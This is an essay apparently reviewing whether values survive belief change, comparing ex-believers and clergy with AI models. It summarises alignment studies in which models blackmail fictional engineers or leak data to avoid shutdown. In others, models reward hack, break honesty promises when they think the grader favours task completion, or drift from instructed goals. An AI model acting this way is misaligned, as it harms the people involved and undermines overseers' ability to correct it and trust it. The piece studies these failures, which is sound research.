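The predictor now scores the kitchen, which has no coins, above the hall. A policy trained on these predictions will learn to look for dust. Unlike the robot in Dai's story, this robot does not crash. Its predictor still returns a score for every room, so the owner may not notice the problem until she looks in the coin jar.

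The coins and the information about them are unchanged. With weights of ½ and ½, the predictor would again give 3 for the hall and 0 for the kitchen. Training that rewards only accurate predictions of the robot's observations does not supply those weights, because it does not favor one way of storing the information over another.

A continuing reward signal does supply them. Suppose the robot visits the hall, predicts 4 and receives 3. The training procedure changes the weights just enough to correct the error, with the bigger change to the weight attached to the larger number. The weights become 0.8 and −0.1, which give 3 for the hall. In the kitchen, the prediction is now 4.5 and the reward is 0, so the next correction changes the weights to 0.35 and 0.35. After one more visit to each room they are 0.485 and 0.485, and further visits bring them closer to ½. The robot doesn't need to know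 that its world model has changed, as long as it keeps finding out how many coins there were.

The damage is worse if the new model throws information away. If it stored only the total number of objects, a room with three coins and one dust ball would look the same as a room with one coin and three dust balls, and no weights in the reward predictor could give them different values. The reward signal would have to change the world model as well as the predictor. This happens in DreamerV3's training, where errors in predicting reward also adjust the world model, so training favors keeping the information the reward depends on. The two components therefore change together during ordinary training. The danger comes when the world model keeps learning after the rewards stop.

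Designers already build agents that learn without live rewards. Later in 2025, Hafner and two colleagues described Dreamer 4, which learned to reach diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. If the game changed afterwards and the world model had to learn the new version, the old recordings would not include rewards for anything new.

### Habits without a signal

Trained behaviour might persist through a change of world model, as a habit does, depending on what it takes as input. Suppose the robot's policy has learned to go wherever the first number in the internal state is larger. Under the old model the robot goes to the hall, and under the new one it goes to the kitchen, even though the policy hasn't changed. A policy that responded directly to the camera image, by moving towards small round shiny things, would still work, because the camera produces the same images whatever the world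 model does with them.

This may be part of why people's feelings survive a change of belief. A new view about God or atoms will not disturb pity that responds to a crying face, but pity that responds to a conclusion, such as the thought that a soul is in danger, could disappear along with the conclusion. On this account, feeling protects a value only when it responds to something other than the revised belief.

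In a language model, the division between world model and policy is much less clear, because the same weights store what the model has learned about the world and determine how it behaves. Training it on new facts could therefore leave its behavior unchanged or change it in ways nobody intended, and we can't tell from the robot example which would happen.

### The cost of keeping the signal on

If a designer leaves the reward on permanently, it will keep correcting the predictor towards whatever produces the signal, which may not be what the designer wanted. If the robot's reward comes from a camera that counts round shiny objects in a jar, the same corrections that repaired its predictor will also teach it that bottle caps are as good as coins. A more capable robot might learn to hold one coin in front of the camera all day. De Blanc preferred to write the goal into the agent because an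 agent might manipulate a reward. Holding the weights fixed removes the incentive to do that, but it also removes the means of repairing the predictor.

People face the same trade-off, because their feelings keep correcting them but they can also learn to produce those feelings directly, with drugs or by thinking well of themselves. The correction can help them. The Polish teenagers who feared divine punishment as they left the Church gradually became indifferent, perhaps because the punishment never came.

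As a compromise, the robot's designer could store some old camera images with the number of coins in each. Whenever the world model changed, the designer could run the images through the new model and refit the predictor to the recorded counts. The robot could not gain anything by tampering with the camera, since the counts would already be fixed. But the recordings would only cover cases like those in the images. If the owner began to keep plastic arcade tokens around the house, and no old image showed one, the stored counts would not determine whether the robot should collect them.

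## Field studies: losing the belief, losing the community, or losing both

The reward signal can repair the coin robot's goal only while the robot keeps receiving it. People get some of their continuing correction from other people. If a man skips his turn at the food bank, other churchgoers will bring it up on Sunday, whether or not he still believes in God. If other people maintain his commitment, we would expect him to keep it while he stays in their company and drop it some time after he leaves.

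To test this, we need people who have lost either the belief or the community, but not both. People of each kind exist, as do people who have lost both.

| | Inside the community | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Believes | Churchgoing believers | Devout people without friends at church |
| Does not believe | Clergy who lost their faith but stayed; atheists with friends at church | People who left a closed community and its beliefs |

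### Clergy who stopped believing

In *Preachers who are not Believers* (2010), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the clinical social worker Linda LaScola report confidential interviews with five Protestant ministers who still led congregations but no longer believed what those congregations thought they did. They found the ministers through an organisation for progressive Christians and through a former minister who had written about losing his faith, so the five are not typical clergy.

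Three of the five pastors had redefined God more than they had stopped believing in him. Wes, a Methodist, thought of God as a kind of poetry that people write, and Darryl, a Presbyterian, said his view was close to pantheism. The other two had stopped believing altogether. Jack, a Southern Baptist, had decided about ten years earlier to read the whole Bible carefully to get closer to his faith, and he ended up an atheist. Adam, of the Church of Christ, began reading critics of Christianity to answer them, and within weeks he wondered whether they were right. Both had built their working lives on their faith, so they lost much more than the typical survey respondent who has left a religion.

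Neither Jack nor Adam became indifferent to other people. Jack told LaScola that "the love stuff is good" and that a person could still live by it. He was proud of how he had comforted the bereaved, always without telling them that the dead were in heaven. Adam promised the old professor who was counselling him that he would back off if the professor's own faith began to weaken.

Other things kept them performing their religious duties. Adam got through Sunday services by thinking of them as play-acting. Jack said that if someone gave him $200,000 to clear his debts, he would resign that week. He also had no friends outside the church, and he expected the news to turn his wife's life upside down. Money, friends and family were keeping him in a job he no longer believed in, but he did not say he would give up his sympathy for the bereaved if he had the money.

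Adam's view of honesty had changed, though. He had once thought of hypocrisy as a sin, but now he thought of it as not being forthright, which he felt his situation justified. He may have lost a religious reason for honesty, or he may have been excusing what his job required. We can't tell which, because the loss of belief and the pressure to stay both pushed him toward the same view.

A later book by the same two researchers covers 35 white Americans: 27 ministers with congregations, five seminary students and three professors (Sutton, 2014, *Why clergy lose their faith*). Some had left and some had stayed, but they chose which to do, and someone with savings or a sympathetic family can leave more easily. Differences between the two groups may therefore not come from leaving itself. In The Humanist's review, *Caught in the Pulpit*, a man who had himself preached while doubting says the prospect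 of losing his community made him tremble more than any problem with the doctrine did.

### Friends at church

The political scientists Robert Putnam and David Campbell ran a larger study, interviewing about 3,000 Americans in 2006 and again in 2007. *American Grace* (Putnam, 2010), a lecture based on their book, reports that religious people volunteer more than others, give more and join more groups, even when the cause is secular. Among people who attend services equally often, belief in God, belief in heaven or hell, prayer and fear of sin make no further difference. A person who goes to church only to keep a spouse company does more for the neighbourhood than a devout believer who never goes.

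The most important measure is an index Putnam calls "church friends", which combines how many close friends a person has in the congregation, how often she discusses religion with friends and family, and whether she belongs to small groups there. The table compares the quarter of people with the lowest scores to the quarter with the highest, after adjustment for age, education, income, attendance, general sociability and other differences.

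| Activity | Fewest church friends | Most church friends |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to three or more civic groups | 15% | 43% |
| Worked to solve a community problem | 20% | 42% |
| Volunteered for a non-religious cause | 35% | 62% |
| Gave money to a non-religious cause | 62% | 73% |

Once Putnam accounts for church friends, even attendance no longer makes a difference. Religion News Service's *Religious people are better citizens, study says* (2009) reports that regular attenders with no friends at church resemble secular people in their civic life. After a third round of interviews in 2011, Putnam wrote in *What's So Darned Special about Church Friends?* (2012) that atheists with friends at church were as generous as the most religious person there. His team found the same pattern in a second national survey. Lewis, MacGregor and Putnam report in *Religion, Networks, and Neighborliness*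 that having many religious friends explains the effect of attendance on several kinds of civic activity.

The repeated interviews make a causal reading more plausible. People who gained a church friend tended to become more generous afterwards, and people who lost one tended to become less so. A fixed trait, such as inborn kindness, cannot explain a change within one person. Putnam also adjusted for marriage, children and years in the same town. But something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a woman who recovers from a long illness might make friends at church and start volunteering in the same year, without either causing the other. Like most of the survey results, the figures also rely on self-reports.

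Despite its name, the index may measure devotion as well as company, because someone who joins a prayer group and talks about God every week scores highly on it.

Belief may also matter more than the adjusted figures suggest, because it can bring people to church. Suppose 60 of every 100 believers have friends at church, compared with 10 of every 100 unbelievers, and that 60 per cent of people with church friends volunteer and 40 per cent of the rest do, whatever they believe. Then 52 per cent of believers volunteer and 42 per cent of unbelievers, although belief makes no difference among people with the same friends. A man with church friends who loses his faith but stays in the church still has a 60 per cent chance of volunteering. If losing his faith leads him to drift away from the church and those friends, his chance falls to 40 per cent.

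Someone who leaves a church may be just as committed to helping as before, but help less because nobody asks him anymore. Putnam says early analyses suggest that being asked is part of the reason church friends make people more likely to help, but not all of it. His other guesses include sharing births and funerals, and a mild competition to be the nicest person in the group. Friends at work do not have the same effect, so seeing people often is not enough. Putnam had not found a secular group with as strong an effect, but he had not ruled out that one could exist.

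Religious teaching seems to make a smaller, separate contribution. About 48 per cent of the least religious Americans agreed that people should look after themselves and not worry too much about others, compared with 26 per cent of the most religious. Putnam estimates that such differences in altruism explain 10 to 25 per cent of the gap in good neighbourliness.

### Volunteering as part of who someone is

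Young suggested that leavers in the New Zealand panel kept volunteering because they saw themselves as volunteers. If so, their volunteering did not depend on faith or on friends.

Putnam's repeated interviews count somewhat against this as a full explanation. If identity changes slowly, a person's volunteering should stay steady when she gains or loses a friend, but on average it changed. There is also a hint that the effect on generosity does not depend on religious identity in particular. Lim and Putnam's *Religion, Social Networks, and Life Satisfaction* found that friends in the congregation make people happier only if religion is a strong part of their identity, but Putnam did not find that restriction for generosity.

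However, a person's idea of herself as a helper may depend on friends who treat her as one, which would make identity and community hard to separate. To distinguish them, researchers could ask churchgoers how important volunteering is to their identity, then follow those who move to a new town and lose their church friends but keep their faith.

### Leaving a closed community

People who leave a closed religious community can lose their beliefs and their community at the same time. For *Disaffiliation from Jewish Ultra-Orthodox Communities*, Velan, Tawil and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had left ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel two decades earlier. Velan and colleagues compare these communities to the Amish and Jehovah's Witnesses, which also discourage contact with outsiders and shun members who break the rules.

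The effects on leavers can be severe. The Jerusalem Post reports a survey of 781 former members of ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel, the United States, Canada and Britain. Many had lost their friends and their sense of purpose and were vulnerable to depression and anxiety. Ben-Gurion University, where one of the researchers works, says that adjusting became little easier with time, and that leaving with a partner or close friend reduced depression only slightly.

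But most studies of leavers measure distress, which is weak evidence of whether these people still keep their promises or help strangers. Nishma Research's survey of 885 formerly Orthodox Jews comes closest to measuring commitments. In The Forward's *Ex-Orthodox feel pushed from their communities but still cherish being Jewish*, Nishma's director, Mark Trencher, says that people from the strictest groups kept less of their beliefs and practices than others did. Their families were also slower to accept them.

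We would expect this whether or not community held the practices in place. People who leave the strictest groups lose the most community, but those groups also have more rules that nobody would follow without a religious reason, and the people who leave them may have objected to more from the start. Jewish Journal warns that the survey is not a scientific sample. Nishma also ran it with Footsteps, an organisation that helps people leave, so people who needed help may be overrepresented.

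People's motives for leaving also complicate the comparison. The ten women interviewed for *Narratives of Not Belonging* had felt out of place since early youth and had questioned their community's values before they left. Grubbs (2022) helped conduct a web survey of 206 people who had left Orthodox Judaism, many of whom were strongly drawn by the freedom to think and live as they chose. A woman who never accepted her community's rules about women has not lost a commitment when she stops obeying them.

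The Times of Israel's *Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle* describes Israelis who leave ultra-Orthodox communities, many of whom remain religious. Those who keep their faith would make a useful comparison with Jack and Adam if researchers asked both groups the same questions about how they treat other people.

Communities can also work against a commitment. *Grieving the Living*, a study of former Jehovah's Witnesses, includes a woman it calls Sophie, whose church leaders told her not to report domestic violence to the police. She exposed it anyway, and the study reports that the church expelled her and that she lost all her friends there. Her teenage daughter refused to shun her and left too. Sophie's commitment lasted without her congregation's approval, but she still had her parents, who were Jewish, and later found support among former members online.

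### What an AI system has in place of neighbours

The field evidence suggests that other people sustain some of a person's conduct, especially conduct they ask for and can see. Instructions from the company that deploys it, people who check its work, retraining, and other AI systems could have a similar effect on an AI system.

Deployers usually give a language model written instructions at the start of every conversation. This is a little like reciting a creed each week, except that the model need not remember anything in between. If a revision removes only the model's reason for a rule, the instruction can keep its behavior the same, because the model still receives the rule in every conversation. The instruction cannot do this if the revision changes what the model takes its words to mean. Suppose a hospital tells an assistant never to discuss patients with callers. The old model counts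 everyone with a medical record as a patient. After further training, the new model puts people who have gone home in a separate category, "former patients", and starts discussing them with callers. It is still following the hospital's unchanged instruction as it now understands it.

A reviewer reading the conversations might catch this, but if the new behaviour appears in one conversation in 1,000, she has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it in 200 chosen at random. She would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance, and she would still have to recognise the problem.

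The clergy show that people can see someone every week without noticing that his beliefs have changed. None of the five could recall an ordination committee asking whether he believed in God. Dennett and LaScola think that bishops, who are short of ministers, don't much want to know. The sermons sounded much the same, and ambiguous language hid the change. Reviewers who judge a model only by whether its answers sound right are in a similar position to the congregation.

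People also behave well because they expect others to notice. A reviewer who reads the records afterwards affects a model this way only if the model represents her as watching. Researchers can test whether this matters by changing what a model believes about its users.

Retraining can restore the old conduct, as the continuing reward did for the coin robot. If developers retrain only when someone complains, retraining depends on people noticing the problem just as much as human review does. If they rerun stored examples after every update, as the robot's designer could with the old camera images, nobody has to suspect a problem first. The hospital's assistant would fail an example about a patient who had gone home, but only if someone had stored one. Retraining might also leave a system in something like Adam's position on Sundays, saying the right words in the situations the examples cover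 while its world model remains changed.

Other AI systems could check more conversations than people can, and could ask and remind one another as church friends do. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 10 per cent of rule breaches. If five checkers fail independently, all five will miss about one breach in 100,000. But copies of one model with the same instructions will share its misreadings. A second copy may still catch a careless slip, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If 8 of the 10 percentage points come from a shared misreading, however, no number of copies will reduce the failure rate below 8 per cent.

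A world-model revision is the worst case for using identical copies to check each other, because it changes the weights they share. If the revision leads an assistant to put discharged patients in a new category, the copy that checks it makes the same change at the same moment. By contrast, when one man in a congregation loses his faith, his wife and friends usually still have theirs, and they hold him to what he used to think. Shared training can weaken human checks too. Dennett and LaScola argue that ministers who learned the same awkward history of the Bible at seminary silently agree not to mention it.

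A better checker would be a copy of the model that the developers saved before the update, since its categories have not changed. It would use the old meaning of "patients" and flag the new model's discussion of someone who had gone home. A system from another developer might also help, to the extent that its training data differed. Of these arrangements, the saved copy comes closest to the friends who stay behind in the church, because it can block an action without any person noticing the revision. But it would flag improvements as readily as mistakes, and it would uphold a bad rule as firmly as Sophie's church leaders did. Someone still has to review the disagreements and decide which model's interpretation is better.

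## Experiments on language models: implanted beliefs and taught reasons

Researchers have much more control over a language model than over a student or a believer. They can train a false belief into one copy, leave another copy alone, and give both the same choices. They can also teach a model a value together with a reason for it, and know exactly which reason it received.

### Implanting a belief

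*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller, selected dataset. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, the data consists of generated texts that treat a chosen claim as true, so that the model comes to believe it. This imitates how a language model learns most of what it knows, from documents whose writers take many facts for granted.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such beliefs go. For each of 24 false claims, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, and wrote and revised documents of those kinds. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The ordinary pages helped stop the model from bringing up the claim when answering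 unrelated questions.

One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model could learn to repeat that sentence without believing it, so the researchers set tasks in which the temperature mattered only indirectly. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain the safety rules of commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. They also told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In addition, they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

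Most of the implanted beliefs survived all of this, but those that contradicted basic science were much weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A new baking temperature changes only an estimated amount, not the model's ontology. A world-model revision would contradict much more of what the model had learned, and the method worked worst on claims like that. Slocum and colleagues also note that they implanted beliefs about facts, not about what is good.

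Developers can instead state a claim in the model's instructions. Models usually act on such a claim, but they drop it more readily under pressure than one learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make prompted beliefs stronger. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact stated at the top, to teach the model to treat any statement in that position as true. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the model behaved as if the stated fact were true 86 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent before. When a user pushed back, it still gave up more of these beliefs than models that had learned the same kind of fact through fine-tuning. A prompted belief can therefore look like a trained one in ordinary conversation but be easier to dislodge.

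### When a new belief changes conduct

Whether human reviewers can influence a model as churchgoers influence one another depends partly on whether its beliefs about people affect what it does. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on matched sets of about 12,000 documents describing how people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks and settings and differed only in users' motives. For example, a researcher reviews a field to make its findings accessible to the public in one set, and to mislead funders and disadvantage rival groups in another.

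The copy that had read about exploitative users suspected bad intentions behind 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other copies. Kumar and colleagues also had the models play a trust game. A player starts with $10 and can send some of it to a partner, who receives three times the amount and may return part of it. When the records showed that the partner had returned little in ten earlier exchanges, the distrustful copy sent an average of 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. In a simulation where groups shared a resource, adding one distrustful agent to four others made all 15 groups run out of the resource within a year. When the added agent was trusting, 14 of 15 groups lasted.

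The documents described only people who use chatbots, but the distrust extended to people in general and was strongest toward chatbot users. When the records showed ten exchanges in which the partner had returned plenty of money, the distrustful copy sent about $7.30 to an unspecified person and $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. The trusting copy sent about $8.60 to each. The distrustful copy's behavior did not always match its answers to a questionnaire about trust. It scored low on the questionnaire, but when it had no record of its partner, it sent more money than the original model.

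In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed a belief that is closer to a belief in God, namely what a model believes about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one version of each copy on documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another version on documents claiming the reverse. Each version then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

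| Saved copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later copy kept its word mainly when it believed the grader wanted it to, like a man who is honest because he thinks God rewards honesty. Further training had made its conduct depend more on this belief. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, the approval such a model pursues is undefined, so what its developers intended no longer constrains its conduct. This is very nearly de Blanc's problem, because the goal refers to something missing from the agent's situation.

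Their experiment changed what the grader preferred but left the grader in the model's ontology, so it did not go that far. The documents may also have affected honesty in general. In the earlier copy, both sets made broken promises less common than before the fine-tuning, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty at length.

Conduct can also influence belief. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote the reactions from one of six beliefs about oneself, such as that one is incapable, but hardly ever named the belief. They then gave the models a questionnaire about 96 situations, with one possible reply for each of the six beliefs. On types of question that the training had not covered, the models chose the reply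 matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points above the 17 per cent expected by chance.

The effect also appeared outside the questionnaire. On factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable replied "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The theory of human thinking behind cognitive behavioural therapy had predicted that a single belief about the self would spread like this. Wu and colleagues caution that other theories that sort such beliefs in the same way would predict it too.

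So if a developer trains a model only in how to behave, the model may acquire a belief that fits the behaviour and act on it in other situations. A polite manner that a model absorbed from its training text may reflect more belief than it appears to.

### Teaching the reasons for a value

Developers increasingly specify a model's goals in long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. De Blanc's programmer could write down only what an agent should value, but these documents can also explain why. Researchers have begun to test what the explanations add.

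In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between a model's initial training on general text and its fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, which they call midtraining, they trained models on generated documents that discuss a specification. For one experiment, they wrote two specifications that endorse the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One based the preferences on the idea that affordable things are better, and the other on a liking for American culture.

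Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B each learned one of the specifications, then received identical fine-tuning on conversations about cheese. The copy that had learned about affordability then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations fitted both values, as Armstrong's pictures fitted both the smile and the label, so the stated reason determined which value each model learned. If Haidt is right, people often judge first and find reasons later, whereas these models learned the reason first, and it affected how far their preferences extended beyond cheese.

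Li and colleagues also tried the method on higher-stakes behavior. In their test, the model manages a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did something harmful.

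| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the lowest rates. But the documents helped less as the researchers added more conversations, and for Qwen3-32B, a large enough set of conversations with reasoning brought the rate near zero without any documents.

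The researchers then compared three specifications with the same five rules. One stated the rules without explanation, one explained the values behind each rule, and one broke each rule into many narrower ones. Explanations and narrower rules both reduced harmful conduct, but they differed more in how often the model misused a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20 per cent of the time with the bare rules, 12 per cent with narrower rules and 2 per cent with explanations. An assistant that knows a hospital's rule exists to protect people's privacy would have some basis for applying it to people who have gone home, even if it no longer classes them as patients.

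In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe similar work on Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then produced new transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on the best of these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, although the assistant had behaved acceptably in both sets of transcripts.

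In the most efficient training data, a user rather than the assistant faced the ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the transcripts that resembled the tests. To produce the advice, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Rewriting changes tone, detail and judgment as well as the reasons given, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons alone made the difference.

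Documents helped here too. Generated texts about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI characters, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The timing of such documents may not matter much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added documents about the behaviour of AI systems to a model's initial training. Models given favourable documents throughout ended up misaligned in 13.2 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent for models given them only at the very end.

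### Later training against earlier reasons

The models in these studies then trained on conversations that agreed with the documents, or at least did not contradict them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some of the later training contradicts the documents.

The models act as dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships. Some models learned from documents that good dispatchers follow a charter with seven rules, and others learned that good dispatchers maximise profit. The researchers then trained both groups on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. On decisions where the two conflicted, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2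 per cent) with decisions that favoured profit over the charter. After this training, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although it had read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who obey it.

By the definition used here, the model had lost most of its commitment, but an interviewer would not have noticed. The model still recited the charter and claimed to prefer following rules to making money. Elliot, too, could state rules he no longer followed.

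The researchers also varied the price of the crew that the charter required. A model trained on the ambiguous examples kept following the charter as the price rose. After training with the 164 contrary examples, the model chose that crew much less often as it became more expensive. The surveys of former believers could not detect this kind of weakening.

Documents also did little to teach rules that the later examples left out. When the example decisions demonstrated only five of the seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never read about the charter. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37 and 26 per cent.

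Kutasov and colleagues found, by contrast, that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is probably mostly because their training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods than those they could reconstruct from public information.

A model can also accept a new belief and keep a reaction that belongs to the old one. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a trick, such as ending a program before its code can be tested. Models that learn to do this in training can become worse in unrelated ways, such as being more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Earlier researchers had found they could prevent these wider effects by saying in the model's training instructions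 that the tricks were acceptable. Jose and Stastny wondered whether a model that already believed the tricks were acceptable would still need the instruction.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model seemed convinced: it approved of reward hacking, applied the new view in related tasks, and defended it in debates. The researchers then trained it on coding problems that rewarded hacking. Its average score for misaligned conduct, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.37 and 0.55 across separate runs. Models that had learned to hack without reading the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the new belief had made the misaligned conduct worse.

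The method did work when the researchers taught a new connection. When the documents linked reward hacking to ethical stances that the model had no reason to associate with it, a model that learned to reward hack also took on those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, such training can add an association but does not easily override one. The model resembles the former believers who no longer believe in God but still half believe in hell. It had presumably learned to link reward hacking with misconduct from countless texts in which cheats are bad characters, and 56,000 documents did not undo that. Jose and Stastny think the documents may even have strengthened the link, since the model misbehaved more on one of the tests before it had learned any reward hacks.

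### Keeping to an instructed goal

Most people who deploy a model don't train it, but give it a goal in its instructions and expect it to keep to that goal through a long task. *Goal drift* is a gradual departure from an instructed goal. It can happen without any change to the model's weights or to the concepts in the goal, so it gives some idea of how stable instructed goals are without the added difficulty of a revised world model.

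Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models each manage an imaginary investment fund. They instructed the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Over 30 quarters, they also sent it news stories and emails that argued for the opposite goal without ordering it to change. They measured drift by how much less of its budget the model invested in line with its goal under this pressure than without it. A model that invested 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2.

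Every model drifted to some extent. With a plainly worded instruction, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The scores fell substantially when the model was also told that this was its "one and only goal". The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

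Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on models released later, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models hardly drifted under the same pressure. The researchers then had them take over a simulation in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had already drifted for 30 rounds. Several, shown the record of the older model's choices, continued in the same direction even though their instructions still contained the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

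In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds. The researchers then rewrote the original instruction so that the goal had always been low emissions, and let the model continue from its own record. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude usually switched when it could reason at length before acting. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that carried on failed to notice the new instruction or gave more weight to their own past conduct. Either way, the record of past choices sustained the goal after the instruction that created it was gone. Similarly, a man who has visited sick neighbours every week for years might continue after losing his original reason, partly because it is what he does.

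A model's existing values also matter. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies three likely causes of drift in coding agents instructed to follow a constraint: how well the constraint fits the model's values, how much pressure there is to break it, and how much context has built up.

### The missing test

None of these experiments quite reproduces a loss of faith. Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues gave models reasons for their values and left those reasons in place. Baines and colleagues overturned a value with contrary examples, but those examples did not make the documents' account of the charter false. Slocum and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues told models that their training had been false, much as psychologists told students that their scores on the suicide notes meant nothing. Many of the models' beliefs survived, but the researchers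 measured only the beliefs, not any values that depended on them. Højmark and colleagues came closest, because they changed a belief and measured conduct that turned out to depend on it. But no one had taught o3 to keep promises for the grader's sake, and the two versions received opposite beliefs instead of losing one they had held.

No published study appears to have taught a model a value with a reason, refuted the reason, and then compared the model with one that never had the value. The dispatchers would be good subjects because their world is fictional, so earlier training has taught the models nothing about it. Suppose documents teach a model to send only rested crews, because tired crews run aground on a certain reef. The model is then trained on a second set of documents, in which surveyors search for the reef and find that it never existed. The experiment needs four copies of the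 model.

| Copy | First documents | Second documents | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its reason | The rule and the reef | Unrelated subjects | Believer |
| Loses its reason | The rule and the reef | The reef does not exist | Person who left a religion |
| Never had a reason | The rule only | The reef does not exist | Person with a habit of unknown origin |
| Never had the rule | Unrelated subjects | The reef does not exist | Person who was never religious |

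Each copy would choose between a rested crew and a cheaper, tired one, before and after the second set of documents. Suppose the copy that keeps its reason chooses the rested crew 90 per cent of the time at the end, the copy that never had the rule does so 20 per cent of the time, and the copy that loses its reason falls from 90 per cent to 55. The copy that lost its reason has then kept half of the rule's effect, since 55 is halfway between 20 and 90.

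Comparison with the copy that never had a reason shows how much of the fall comes from losing the reason. News that a reef does not exist makes sailing sound safer, which could make any dispatcher care less about tired crews. If the copy that never had a reason fell from 90 to 80, about 10 points of the other copy's 35-point fall would reflect that general effect, leaving about 25 for the loss of the reason. The copy that keeps its reason shows whether further training of any kind weakens the rule.

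Researchers would also need to check that the model no longer held the reason. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned a series of facts and lost the ability to answer questions about earlier ones. When training had taught a fact by repeating the same statement, the weights still kept about 69 per cent of the boost that training had given to the statement's probability. A model that denies the reef exists could therefore still hold a trace of that fact that affects its choices. Tasks like the oven tasks of Slocum and colleagues would help test for this. Researchers could ask the model to plan a route or estimate the cost of insuring a ship, and see whether its answer still allows for the reef.

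The choices should vary in how much the model gives up by obeying its rule, since the charter experiment suggests that a weakened rule can look intact when obeying it takes little sacrifice. The model should also make some decisions immediately and others after reasoning at length. Longer reasoning might lead it to notice that the rule no longer has a purpose, and perhaps to think of a new purpose, such as the welfare of the sailors.

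The same experiment could test a re-description if the second set of documents instead reported that the reef is real but made of old shipwrecks, so tired crews are in as much danger as before. A model that gave up its rule after reading this would have the coin robot's problem. If it kept the rule after the re-description but gave it up after the deletion, it would be acting on the reason it had learned.

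## Arguments for and against carrying the human evidence over to AI

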